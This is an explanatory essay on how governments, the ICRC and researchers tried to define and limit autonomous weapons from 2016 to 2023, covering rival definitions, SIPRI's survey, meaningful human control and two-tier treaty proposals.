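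### Five weapons, function by function

The table below applies the 2016 definition to five weapons. The mine works like the CAPTOR, and the loitering munition works like Israel's Harpy, which patrols an area and attacks radars that match its stored signatures. "Selecting" is used in the narrow sense of settling on the target.

| Weapon | Moving | Searching or detecting | Identifying | Tracking | Selecting | Using force | Autonomous? |
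| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remotely piloted drone with automated flight | Machine | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | No |
| Ship's defence gun in automatic mode | Fixed to the ship | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine, though a person can stop it | Yes |
| Sensor-fused sea mine | Fixed to the seabed | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Yes |
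| Anti-radar loitering munition | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Yes |
| Missile locked on by its operator | Machine | Person | Person | Machine | Person | Person launches it | No |

Movement is again a poor guide to whether a weapon's critical functions run without a person. The mine stays in place but carries out every step from detection onwards on its own, while flying is the only thing the drone does on its own.

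The missile is a mixed case because it tracks its target and steers towards it. Alan Schuller, a US Marine officer who taught at the Naval War College, explained at Versoix why this does not count as selecting the target. If a person gives a machine a narrowly defined target, and the machine finds and attacks precisely that target, the person selected it, even though the machine's task may be technically difficult.

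The answer is much less clear for a slightly different weapon, a munition that an operator sends to a particular field to find and attack a tank. A speaker at the 2014 meeting used this sort of weapon as an example of a semi-autonomous system. The ICRC's 2016 background paper notes that some states take that view, but it still lists such munitions among weapons with autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. If the field contains only one tank, the person has more or less chosen that tank. If it contains nine tanks and a few farm vehicles, the munition selects which vehicle to attack. The definition sets no threshold between these cases, and it is hard to see how a short definition could include one.

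The table also leaves out what people do before a weapon starts. Merel Ekelhof, then at VU University Amsterdam, described how NATO forces plan an attack, with people choosing and studying targets, matching weapons to them and limiting where and for how long a weapon may operate. She argued that people dominate this process as a whole, even when they have no direct control over the final selection and attack. This is why three weapons with the same "Yes" can be so different. The gun's crew is watching it, the munition's users have at least chosen the area and the type of radar, and the people who laid the mine may have left weeks ago.

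Roff raised a problem that affects any table that lists weapons one by one. A commander could send out several semi-autonomous machines that share information and pass tasks between them. No single machine would count as autonomous, but the group might choose the targets, while the commander knew only the area the targets would be in. Someone would notice this by looking at the functions across the whole operation, but not by applying the definition to each machine in turn.

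### Too many old weapons?

Some participants at Versoix thought the definition was too broad. It includes weapons that states have used for decades and regard as legal, which they saw as a particular problem for regulation. One participant wanted a narrower definition so that states could agree on rules. Another argued that the complete weapon should be assessed, and that autonomy in particular functions does not necessarily make a weapon autonomous.

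The practical side of this objection is strong under the consensus rule, because any state with an air-defence gun could block a text that seemed to threaten it. Supporters of a ban also have reason to worry, because a debate about ships' guns could take up time they want to spend on future weapons.

Schuller made a related objection on legal grounds. He called autonomous weapons an "overly broad category" for drafting legal principles, and thought that "select and engage" described an important kind of automation without showing which weapons were objectionable. He wanted lawyers to look for combinations of functions that hand the decision to kill to a machine. His test was whether a person could reasonably predict that the weapon would comply with the law. A defence gun would probably pass without a special exemption. But two armies might disagree about what is reasonable to predict, and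 both would be reluctant to share their test results.

The ICRC replied that the definition was meant to set the scope of the discussion, not to lead to a prohibition or any other new rule, and that it deliberately included weapons that might raise no legal problems. A participant who agreed said that a broad definition lets people study existing weapons and work out which features make them lawful. Governments that began with only the worrying weapons would have to decide which ones were worrying before looking at the evidence.

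This is a convincing answer to the charge of banning ships' guns, because a definition can include a weapon without banning it. It is less satisfying as a guide to what governments should do next, because it postpones the question of which autonomous weapons need limits. In 2016 the ICRC listed relevant factors, including the target, the surroundings, the area, the duration and the possibility of human intervention, but gave no values for any of them. The ICRC (2021) proposed rules five years later.

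One speaker in the closing session went further and proposed that governments stop trying to define "autonomous weapon systems" and instead discuss autonomy *in* weapon systems, with a focus on the critical functions. A navy would then have to explain what its gun does without the crew, and under what limits, but would not have to admit that it owned an autonomous weapon. But a participant who described the option of a new treaty thought that states would first have to agree on a definition of the weapons it would prohibit or regulate. The ICRC had already told the meeting that its own definition did not have that purpose.

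## 2016–2019: governments argue over rival definitions

The ICRC had offered its definition to set the scope of a discussion, and said that no rule had to follow from it. Governments could rely less on that assurance once the parties to the CCW had set up the Group of Governmental Experts at the end of 2016. Any protocol the group drafted would apply to the weapons it had described, so every government had a reason to compare each proposed description with the weapons it owned or hoped to buy. The group's 2018 report (United Nations, 2018) lists "characterization of the systems under consideration" first among the topics discussed.

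Governments also disagreed about why they wanted a description of autonomous weapons. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) reports that 19 states and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots were calling for a ban in October 2017, and that most other states had told earlier meetings they were not ready to discuss one. *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017), a dispatch for a disarmament newsletter from the group's first session, reports that a majority favoured a legally binding instrument. Both accounts can be right, because a binding instrument may restrict weapons without banning them.

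### Three meanings of "autonomy"

Part of the quarrel came from the word itself. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), pointed out that people use "autonomy" for at least three separate things:

- the relationship between the person and the machine, which the "loop" labels describe;
- the complexity of the machine, from a mechanical thermostat to a robot that teaches itself to walk;
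- the kind of decision that the machine takes over.

Scharre and Horowitz distinguished a machine's independence from people, its complexity, and the task it performs. A machine can be very independent without being complex, like a thermostat that runs for weeks while its owner is away. A mine and a toaster both use simple switches and work without a person once somebody has set them, but they perform different tasks, and only the mine is a matter for arms control. Scharre and Horowitz concluded that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task. Scharre took the same three-part scheme to the UN meeting in April 2015, in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015).

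Scharre and Horowitz agreed with the ICRC that the tasks that matter are selecting and engaging targets, but disagreed about how many weapons a definition should cover. They thought that a definition covering large parts of today's arsenals was almost certainly wrong, because it would miss what was new about future weapons. They proposed to call a weapon autonomous if it is meant to select and engage specific targets that no person has chosen. They also suggested replacing the word "autonomous" with "self-targeted" and "human-targeted".

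The American HARM missile and Israel's Harpy both home in on radar signals. The HARM has a range of 90 km and flies at over 1,200 km/h, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes and is wasted if the crew has no particular radar in mind. The Harpy can fly 500 km at up to 185 km/h, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search for a radar that nobody has picked out. Its sensor and software need not be more advanced than the HARM's. Scharre and Horowitz's definition therefore makes the HARM human-targeted and the Harpy self-targeted.

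Other writers start from the same two functions but classify some weapons differently. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) includes anti-radiation missiles, such as the HARM, among the weapons that the usual definitions cover. The writers disagree over whether the crew or the missile "selects" the target when the crew fires at a radar it already knows about.

### One munition under rival tests

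The Harpy is useful for comparing the governments' proposals because several of those governments had a stake in it. Israel had sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China, and China had allegedly copied it. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz believed it was the only loitering munition in service. The ICRC's definition plainly covers it.

China gave a very different description in a position paper of April 2018. As Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the paper, it lists five characteristics:

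1. Lethality. A later version of the list explains this as a sufficient lethal payload.
2. Autonomy, in the sense that no person intervenes during the entire process of carrying out a task.
3. Impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the device once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

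The Harpy carries an explosive warhead, so it probably meets the first condition. It may also meet the second and third, because its operators do not supervise it after launch, though someone could object that choosing the search area is part of the task. It fails the fourth because it attacks only radars that match its stored signatures, and the fifth because it does not learn. In a paper published by the United Nations (2022), China presented the same list as the marks of "unacceptable" weapons and discussed weapons that have all five. On that reading, a weapon that fails any one condition falls outside the category.

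A general would probably not want a weapon with all five features, because it would attack its own side, nobody could switch it off, and it would behave in ways its buyers did not expect. International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on this category would add little to existing law, and its signatories would give up nothing. Lawfare calls the description very narrow. An article quoted in *China's Position on Autonomous Weapons* calls it "somewhat narrow", which seems too mild.

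France and Germany concentrated on full autonomy. In a paper for the 2016 meeting, France described LAWS as weapons with no human supervision and no link to the military chain of command. They would be able to move, adapt to their surroundings and fire by themselves, and would probably be able to learn. France said that such weapons did not yet exist. The Harpy had been in service for years, so France cannot have meant to include it. Germany told the group in 2018 that LAWS completely exclude people from decisions about their use, and it treated the ability to learn and to develop self-awareness as essential to autonomy. People decide when and where to launch a Harpy, and it has no self-awareness, so it does not meet Germany's definition either.

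The United States took a third position, arguing that the group did not need a fixed definition. Governments could discuss general characteristics, while the law of war would apply to every weapon, whatever it was called. Washington also resisted defining a category in order to ban it while people were still learning what the technology could do. One of its 2018 papers, which Reaching Critical Will lists among the session's documents, was about the "humanitarian benefits" of these technologies. The Pentagon did have its own definition, though. Under its directive, the Harpy would be an autonomous weapon, and developing such a weapon would require senior approval.

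| Test | Is the Harpy covered? | Deciding point | What the test leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICRC, 2016 | Yes | It finds and attacks radars that nobody has picked | Weapons whose users choose each target |
| China, 2018 | No | It attacks only radars and does not learn | Probably every weapon in service |
| France, 2016 | No | France said that LAWS did not yet exist | Every weapon in service, and future weapons that a person supervises |
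| Germany, 2018 | No | People decide on its use, and it does not learn | Every weapon in service |
| United States in the talks | No answer | There is no agreed definition to apply | Nothing by name, since the group would draw no line |

China, France and Germany appear on Scharre and Horowitz's list of at least 30 countries that had, or were developing, defences that fire by themselves under supervision. The three countries' definitions excluded these defences, as the British one did. China's definition also excluded the Harpy and the PMK-2, a mine in Chinese and Russian service that releases a torpedo when a ship passes. The American position did more to protect future weapons. The United States had retired its own torpedo mine and a loitering anti-ship missile from the 1980s, but Boulanin and Verbruggen report that it was citing autonomy as a cornerstone of its modernisation plans.

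This pattern does not prove that governments wrote their definitions to fit their arsenals. France and Germany could reasonably say that a treaty had a better chance if it left alone the guns that protect ships from missiles, and Scharre and Horowitz, who had no arsenal to protect, also wanted to leave out most existing weapons. But Scharre and Horowitz's wording still covers the Harpy, a munition that searches a wide area for something to destroy. They thought this kind of weapon was the most likely to raise problems soon, and a definition that requires self-awareness or killing that no one can stop leaves it out.

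The delegates' discussion in April 2018 reflected these positions. According to the United Nations summary, they considered whether "lethal" was a useful characteristic, whether a machine that learned might redefine its own targets, and whether the option to abort an attack with a "stop button" should count. Some suggested separating autonomy from automation at the outset, while others preferred a broad spectrum of autonomy. Delegations also wanted to concentrate on the people in the chain of decisions, a suggestion that lasted longer than any of the characteristics.

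### What SIPRI counted

While diplomats argued over categories, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) tried to find out what existing military systems could do. Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen worked on the study for a year and collected data up to April 2017. They examined weapons and unarmed military robots from twelve large arms producers: the United States, Britain, Russia, France, Italy, Japan, Israel, South Korea, Germany, India, Sweden and China. They recorded each system's purpose, users, stage of development and autonomous functions.

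The dataset's sources included company websites, trade guides, newspapers, interviews and YouTube videos. The researchers tried to find at least three independent sources for each system and used a colour code to grade their reliability. Of the 381 systems, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear. Aircraft made up 221 of the total. Developers had finished work on 225 systems and were still working on 131.

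Boulanin and Verbruggen sorted autonomy by function instead of giving each machine a level. A system could appear under several functions.

| Function | All systems | Armed systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobility, such as navigation, take-off and landing | 277 | 83 |
| Targeting | 154 | 130 |
| Intelligence, such as detecting explosives or intruders | 56 | 11 |
| Working with other machines or with troops | 55 | 30 |
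| Monitoring the system's own condition | 42 | 16 |

Mobility was the most common autonomous function overall only because so many unarmed drones can fly a route by themselves. Among armed systems, targeting was the most common.

A person can still decide whether to attack when a weapon's targeting is autonomous. Of the 130 armed systems, 50 used their software to help operators, who decided whether to fire. Another 49 could engage a target without an operator's direct involvement, and most of these protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. The researchers could not tell which group the remaining 31, mainly air defences, belonged to. So between 49 and 80 of the systems met the ICRC's definition.

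The number of systems also depends heavily on the definition. Counting all systems with any autonomous function gives 381, and counting only those that both select and attack targets gives at least 49. China's and Germany's definitions would probably give zero. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that targeting software in service could not learn new signatures after deployment and that machine learning for target recognition was still experimental.

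The survey doesn't measure how common autonomous weapons are in the world's armed forces. It counts types of system, so a gun that dozens of navies use counts the same as a prototype. Boulanin and Verbruggen also left out guided munitions such as torpedoes and cruise missiles, which would have needed a separate study, and did not claim that the list was complete.

A study partly funded by the German foreign ministry recommended that the group discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of LAWS as a category, because the category had "trapped states and experts" in an argument about levels of autonomy. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting had proposed something similar. A few months after the study, Germany gave the group a definition based on complete autonomy.

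Campaigners also found the functional approach useful. *Where to draw the line* (2017), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, appeared the same month as the SIPRI study and identified loitering munitions, unmanned bombers and ground systems by their automated critical functions. Campaigners against future weapons could now cite some existing examples.

However, Boulanin and Verbruggen urged the group to look at swarms and software that processes intelligence as well as targeting, since a list of armed machines can miss such software.

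### Article 36: specify the human control instead

Since 2013, the British group Article 36 had argued that governments should say what they require of people instead of describing the weapons. In particular, it argued that the law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with putting this idea at the centre of the debate.

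The case for the change is partly practical. Speakers at Versoix had already agreed that no clear line separates automation from autonomy, and any boundary engineers draw today may make no sense in ten years. People's obligations to those they attack change much more slowly. A government could refuse to call its gun autonomous and still have to show that a person controls its attacks. Article 36's *Targeting People* (2019) describes its subject without the word "autonomous", as force applied through sensors and stored target profiles, at specific times and places that the people planning the attack do not set.

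Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, reviewed what advocates had written and how armed forces use existing weapons, and found three components of meaningful human control. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to make sure that the attack is lawful. Designers have tested the weapon and instructors have trained its users, so that the control is effective.

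Under this standard, whether a use of the Harpy is acceptable depends on where its users send it. Over an empty desert, an officer who knows that only enemy air defences are transmitting may know enough. Over a city, the same officer would not know whether the radar that the munition finds is beside a hospital, so the second component would be missing. The ICRC's definition classes the Harpy as autonomous in both places. A rule has to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, and Article 36's approach does this better.

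Defenders of the functional approach reply that a requirement for human control must specify what people are to control. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* notes that the ICRC wants human control applied to the critical functions. A drone's fuel pump or automatic landing does not need such control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, agree that talking about control avoids the dispute over autonomy and automation, but say that much remains to be settled about what control requires. Their answer starts from the arguments against machines selecting and engaging targets, which brings the critical functions back into the discussion.

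This reply is sound but incomplete. The functions identify where people need to be in control, and the control standard sets how much control they need. The ICRC had moved some way towards Article 36's position by 2018, when it gave the group a paper on whether ethics provides a basis for human control. The functions alone did not give the ICRC a duty that a commander could carry out.

### Ekelhof: who controls an F-16's bomb?

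Merel Ekelhof criticized both approaches on the basis of military practice. At the ICRC's 2016 meeting, she said that people dominate the planning of attacks. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) argued that any analysis of human control should begin with how armed forces choose targets. Her research drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. In August 2018, on the ICRC's law and policy blog, she described an ordinary mission.

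An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs, at night, under thick cloud and in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended weapon. In the "find" step, the pilot mostly navigates to where the bombs can reach the target. In the "fix" step, the pilot cannot see the target and relies on the aircraft's systems and headquarters' earlier checks. Tracking a building takes no effort. Lawyers, intelligence staff and a commander have already approved the target, so in the "target" step the pilot mainly loads the coordinates. A computer then suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot presses the switch, and the bombs steer themselves.

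In Ekelhof's example, the pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or makes a legal analysis. Article 36 had said that pressing a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without awareness, is not human control in any real sense. By that standard, even an ordinary strike by a piloted aircraft might fail. Ekelhof allowed that one could also argue the opposite, since the pilot expects a known effect on a known target. But she thought the focus on the pilot was misplaced, because control in modern targeting is distributed among many people who make the important decisions at different stages, some before anyone has chosen a weapon. She concluded that governments should ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its targeting decisions.

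Her criticism applies to the ICRC's definition as well as Article 36's. Selecting and attacking come late in targeting, and an observer who watched only those two steps would see a pilot with little to do and miss the staff who chose the compound. Ekelhof warned that new rules based on a mistaken picture of targeting could weaken existing law. She did not spell out how, but an army might, for example, meet a rule about the final moment by giving someone a button to press, and then take less care over the planning.

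The first of two answers to this comes from the researchers who developed the idea of human control. One co-author of the later papers, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, says that the earliest version never required physical control over the weapon, and that later work treats control as layered over time in the systems, processes and doctrine that people build to manage war. So the concept is wider than the one Ekelhof criticised, and her "distributed control" could describe it.

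The second answer is that spreading decisions over many people doesn't make the critical functions any harder to find. Somebody chose the compound as a target, even though it wasn't the pilot. If the same air force sends a Harpy to patrol the same area, no lawyer, intelligence officer or commander has chosen the radar that it hits. The ICRC's phrase "without human intervention" doesn't require the human to be the one who pulls the trigger, so the definition separates the two cases without misdescribing the first.

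That answers Ekelhof's objection for these two weapons, but less well for attacks in which a person formally selects the target while relying entirely on other people, or on software that recommends targets, for information about it. For those attacks, her advice to look at the whole organisation is more useful than asking who selected what.

### The eleven guiding principles

By 2019 the group had three families of definition, two ways of talking about people and less time to choose between them. The parties had cut its meetings for that year from ten days to seven at Russia's insistence, according to SIPRI. Agreement was possible only on general principles. According to Digital Watch, the group drew up a first set in 2018 and added one more in 2019, and the parties to the convention endorsed the result that year. In short, the eleven principles are these:

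1. International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including any LAWS.
2. People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
3. The interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use of LAWS complies with international law.
4. States should ensure accountability, including by keeping these weapons within a responsible human chain of command.
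5. States that study, develop, buy or adopt a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use.
6. They should consider physical security, protection against hacking, and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapon or that it spreads.
7. Risk assessment belongs in design, development, testing and deployment.
8. States should consider how these technologies might help them to comply with the law.
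9. Policymakers should not treat the technologies as if they were human.
10. Policy should not hold back peaceful uses of the same technologies.
11. The CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the subject.

The third principle, added in 2019, comes closest to the argument over control. Governments could accept the phrase "human-machine interaction" whether or not they liked "meaningful human control", because it does not imply that the person is in charge. An operator reading a screen, for example, is interacting with a machine. The full text says that the interaction may take various forms at various stages, which is close to Ekelhof's view of targeting. It also lists factors for deciding how much interaction a weapon needs, including the characteristics of the weapon system "as a whole". None of the eleven principles mentions the critical functions.

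Most of the principles restate duties that states already had, or give advice. None prohibits a weapon, so China could endorse them and keep its Harpys. A government that wanted to ban the Harpy could endorse them too. The principles also do not define LAWS, although most of them are about LAWS. In the same 2019 report, according to Digital Watch, the group left for further work the possible characteristics of these weapons, a shared understanding of the human element in their use, and the type and degree of interaction that the third principle requires.

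## 2019–2023: from defining autonomous weapons to limiting them

By the end of 2019 governments still had no agreed description of LAWS, but they had agreed that people must stay responsible for using them. Militaries and disarmament campaigners could then both work on the question of what people must know, and be able to do, when they use such a weapon. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) credits the term "human control" with shifting the debate from technology and definitions towards people's role in using force.

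The critical functions remained part of this debate. According to *Filling the Empty Box*, an article for the European Society of International Law, most legal and ethical debates already relied on them to identify autonomous weapons. Governments could use the functions to decide which weapons to discuss, and then argue about the conditions for using those weapons.

### Lessons from civilian machines

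In June 2018 the ICRC invited specialists in robotics and artificial intelligence to a meeting on how civilian industries keep control of machines that act by themselves. The ICRC drew on the discussion in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) and submitted a summary to the governmental experts in August 2019.

Under direct control, a person operates every function of a robot. Under shared control, a person operates some functions and supervises the machine as it performs the rest, as when a drone's crew aims and fires while software flies the aircraft. Under supervisory control, the machine does the task while a person watches and can step in. Engineers use supervisory control in space and deep under the sea, where signals take too long for anyone to steer by remote control. It works only if the supervisor can foresee what the machine will do, which requires predictable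 surroundings, and battlefields are rarely predictable.

A supervisor also needs to know what is going on, have enough time to act, and have a means of acting, such as a radio link or a switch. Even then, the ICRC warned, people tend to trust the machine too much, lose track of what it is doing, or feel that it is responsible for the result. Stopping a machine can also be dangerous or come too late. A self-driving car that halts on a busy motorway may cause a crash, and an autopilot that hands over to a pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's state can cause a catastrophe. Some air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before operators could shut the systems down.

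The ICRC also separated reliability from predictability. A reliable weapon consistently works as its makers intended. Predictability can mean knowing how the weapon works or, more broadly, knowing what will happen when someone uses it. An anti-personnel mine may explode every time something over a certain weight presses on it, so it is reliable and its mechanism is understood, but the soldiers who lay it don't know who will step on it, or when. An anti-radar munition that never misses a matching signal has the same problem. This uncertainty comes from letting the surroundings trigger the weapon, so better engineering can't remove it. Limits on the task, place, running time and area can reduce it. The ICRC found that safety standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already impose operational limits, along with human supervision or a fail-safe.

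The comparison with civilian machines supports the kinds of limit better than any particular level of strictness. A factory can put a fence around a robot, and nobody is trying to fool it. In war the enemy jams, deceives and hides, so armies presumably need such limits at least as much as factories do. But civilian standards aim to prevent injuries, whereas weapons are meant to cause them, so an acceptable error rate for a self-driving car does not show what rate would be acceptable for a munition.

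### Three kinds of control

Boulanin and colleagues from SIPRI and the ICRC held a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. Participants worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, varying factors such as the presence of civilians, the target profile and the communication links. No single set of limits suited every case. Boulanin and colleagues sorted the available measures into three groups.

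| Control over | Examples | Why it may not be enough alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weapon | Type of target, narrowness of the profile, running time, search area, number of munitions, automatic shutdown | A truck can stop being a lawful target without changing shape |
| The place of use | Waters or airspace closed to civilians; fences and warnings on land | Armies can rarely keep civilians out of a town |
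| Supervision | A trained operator who watches, can veto an attack and can switch the weapon off | Attention lapses, the weapon may be too fast, and an enemy may jam the link |

Each control can partly make up for weakness in another. A ship facing many missiles at once has to fire faster than its crew can judge each target, so the limits on what it may fire at and where have to be tighter. If an enemy may jam the radio link, the commander has to plan as if nobody will be supervising. A weapon needs less supervision while crossing empty country than once it is armed and searching.

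Boulanin and colleagues thought weapons aimed at people would probably need a supervisor or a remote operator in all circumstances. A soldier may surrender or collapse wounded at any moment, and limits a commander sets beforehand cannot allow for that. But if a person controls each shot, the weapon is no longer autonomous under the ICRC's definition.

Supervision also takes more people than one might expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for a safe ratio of people to robots, which calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. A vehicle with one gun would need three people, and a swarm of 20 drones with one weapon each would need 41. That may be an overestimate for drones that share one display, but an army that needed even close to that many people would lose much of its reason for buying a swarm, which is to field more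 weapons with fewer people.

Ekelhof had stressed how much people decide before anyone launches a weapon. Boulanin and colleagues accept that many people share control, but hold that earlier decisions cannot replace control at the point of use, because the law requires judgements about a specific attack. According to Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, armed forces may therefore need to design and use autonomous weapons at human speed. That would mean sacrificing speed, one of the main advantages armies see in them.

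Workshop participants disagreed about why limits are necessary. Some thought that better technology could one day overcome the legal difficulties, which would make the limits temporary. Others held that the law demands human judgement however good the machine is. In practice, both groups accepted the same three controls. They would disagree about keeping those controls if someone built a machine that distinguished soldiers from civilians better than human soldiers do.

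### An illustration: 40 vehicles and a target profile

Boulanin and colleagues did not specify a maximum duration or area. The invented numbers below show how the limits interact.

A loitering munition is searching an area for a type of military truck. The area also contains 40 civilian vehicles, and in any hour each has a 2% chance of matching the target profile, perhaps because of its load or the angle of the sensor. The expected number of false matches is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 an hour, or 8 in ten hours. If the commander confines the search to a quarter of the area, and the vehicles are spread evenly, it contains ten civilian vehicles and the expected number falls to 0.2 an hour.

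| Search | Civilian vehicles | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole area, 1 hour | 40 | 0.8 | 55% |
| Whole area, 10 hours | 40 | 8 | Over 99.9% |
| Quarter of the area, 1 hour | 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Quarter of the area, 10 hours | 10 | 2 | 87% |

Shrinking the area is only one way to get from 0.8 to 0.2. The commander could run the weapon for 15 minutes, use a profile narrow enough to cut the chance to 0.5%, clear 30 of the vehicles out beforehand, or assign a supervisor who catches three false matches in four. All the controls enter the same product:

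expected false strikes = vehicles × chance per hour × hours × share that the supervisor misses

The product is accurate only if vehicles are spread evenly across the area. Vehicles cluster along roads, so a quarter of the area that includes the main road may contain most of them. The figure for ten hours also assumes that each vehicle has a new 2% chance of a false match every hour. If instead one vehicle in fifty is a model that always matches, the munition would find the same vehicles in the first hour as in the tenth, and the total would stay at 0.8 unless new traffic arrived. A commander therefore needs to know why false matches happen as well as how often. A munition with one warhead can strike only once, however many vehicles match, which is a reason to limit the number of strikes as well as the time and the area.

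### The ICRC's proposals of May 2021

Until 2021 the ICRC had left open whether limits on these weapons should be law, policy or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 the ICRC called for new legally binding rules, in three parts:

- a ban on autonomous weapons whose design or use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects;
- a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people;
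- restrictions on all the others, through a combination of limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, together with supervision and the ability to intervene and switch off in time.

The restrictions largely match the three controls of 2020, and the ICRC based them on existing military practice. Most autonomous weapons then in use attacked military objects, ran for short periods, operated away from civilians and had a human supervisor. The ICRC knew of none in use against people except anti-personnel mines. It worried that armed forces would not maintain this restraint.

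The ban on targeting people rests partly on ethics. A person deciding whether to kill may hold back even when the law allows the attack, and the ICRC argues that a machine matching sensor data to a profile removes that possibility. But a weapon that attacks tanks also kills their crews. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns apply to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, though it finds them most acute when the weapon targets people directly. Boulanin and colleagues observe that applying the principle strictly would allow little besides weapons that shoot down missiles and drones. The ICRC's position is a compromise, with a precedent in the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines.

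Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that machines will follow the law better than people do. The ICRC replies that people use both autonomous and other weapons, so the right comparison is between people attacking targets they have chosen and people attacking targets they have not specifically chosen. This is a good correction, but the ICRC goes too far in concluding that autonomy makes attacks less precise. That depends on which weapon an army would otherwise use. A munition that searches a field for tanks may well do less damage than an artillery barrage over the same field, even though nobody picked the individual tank.

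### The legal argument

The ICRC restated the legal case for these proposals in October 2025. It argues that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so the user must be sure by then that every possible strike will be lawful. It cites the 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. Sari disagrees about when an attack begins. The ICRC's view fits unsupervised weapons better than supervised ones, whose operators can still judge and cancel a strike after activation.

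The ICRC argues, for example, that an attack is indiscriminate and therefore illegal if a commander activates a weapon against a type of troop carrier and could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. The invented munition, with an expected 0.8 false matches an hour, would clearly fail this test. At 0.2, roughly one launch in five or six would produce a false match within the hour, which is hard to call unexpected. The law sets no numerical threshold, and the ICRC's proposal avoids the need for one by confining these weapons to places without civilians.

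Attacks on people raise further problems, partly because no single gesture means surrender everywhere. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC adds that a swarm that cannot recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors, which could violate the old rule against refusing to take prisoners.

Whether a strike is proportionate can depend on facts that a sensor cannot measure. If a commander sends several loitering munitions against radars as part of one attack on an air-defence network, the ICRC allows the commander to weigh each strike in light of the whole attack. If the strikes are unconnected, the commander must justify each one separately. A strike with an identical munition on an identical radar might therefore be lawful in one case and unlawful in the other.

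### The two-tier approach

Diplomats began using the term "two-tier approach" for banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. In 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating others. Argentina and a group of mostly Latin American, African and Asian states wanted a new protocol with both prohibitions and duties.

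States that did not want a new treaty could also use the two-tier structure. China's 2022 paper separated unacceptable weapons from acceptable ones, and in 2023 the United States and six partners, including Britain, Japan and Australia, proposed draft articles with prohibitions and other measures based on existing law. Agreeing on two tiers therefore settled little, because states then disputed which weapons belonged in the prohibited tier.

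| Proposal | What it would ban | What would happen to the Harpy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICRC, 2021 | Unpredictable weapons and those aimed at people | Restricted: only against military radars, for a limited time and area, away from civilians |
| Seven European states, 2022 | Weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | Probably restricted, because commanders decide when and where to launch it |
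| China, 2022 | Weapons with all five of its listed features | Not banned, since it neither learns nor attacks at random |
| United States and partners, 2023 | Weapons that existing law already forbids | Legal if its users follow existing law |

The two-tier approach improves on the earlier argument about definitions. China's 2018 description of autonomous weapons had left the Harpy out of the discussion. With two tiers, a government can admit that a weapon is autonomous without conceding that it should be illegal, and other governments can ask how it will use the weapon.

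### Is existing law enough?

Throughout this period, Russia held that existing international law covers these weapons adequately, and it opposed any binding instrument. The United States also opposed a treaty but was willing to spell out in non-binding form how the law applies. In February 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of artificial intelligence and autonomy.

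There are reasonable arguments for this view. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions do not mention particular technologies, so they already apply to new weapons. States that have joined the 1977 protocol on the conduct of war must also review the legality of new weapons. And a detailed treaty might contain mistakes, for example by banning a munition that would have spared more civilians than the alternatives.

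The ICRC agrees that existing law applies and that a rigorous review should already lead states to many of its proposed limits. Its main reply is that states disagree about what the law requires, including when an attack with one of these weapons begins, so two careful legal reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same munition. In June 2021 SIPRI likewise described important parts of the question as disputed or underexplored. Reviews also face a practical problem, because a weapon that learns may change after approval and would then need another review.

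The ICRC also argues for acting early. The 1868 ban on exploding bullets and the blinding-laser protocol both came before armies had fielded the weapons, and the ICRC counts them among the most successful weapons treaties. Anti-personnel mines were already in wide use when most states banned them in 1997, and they have not disappeared.

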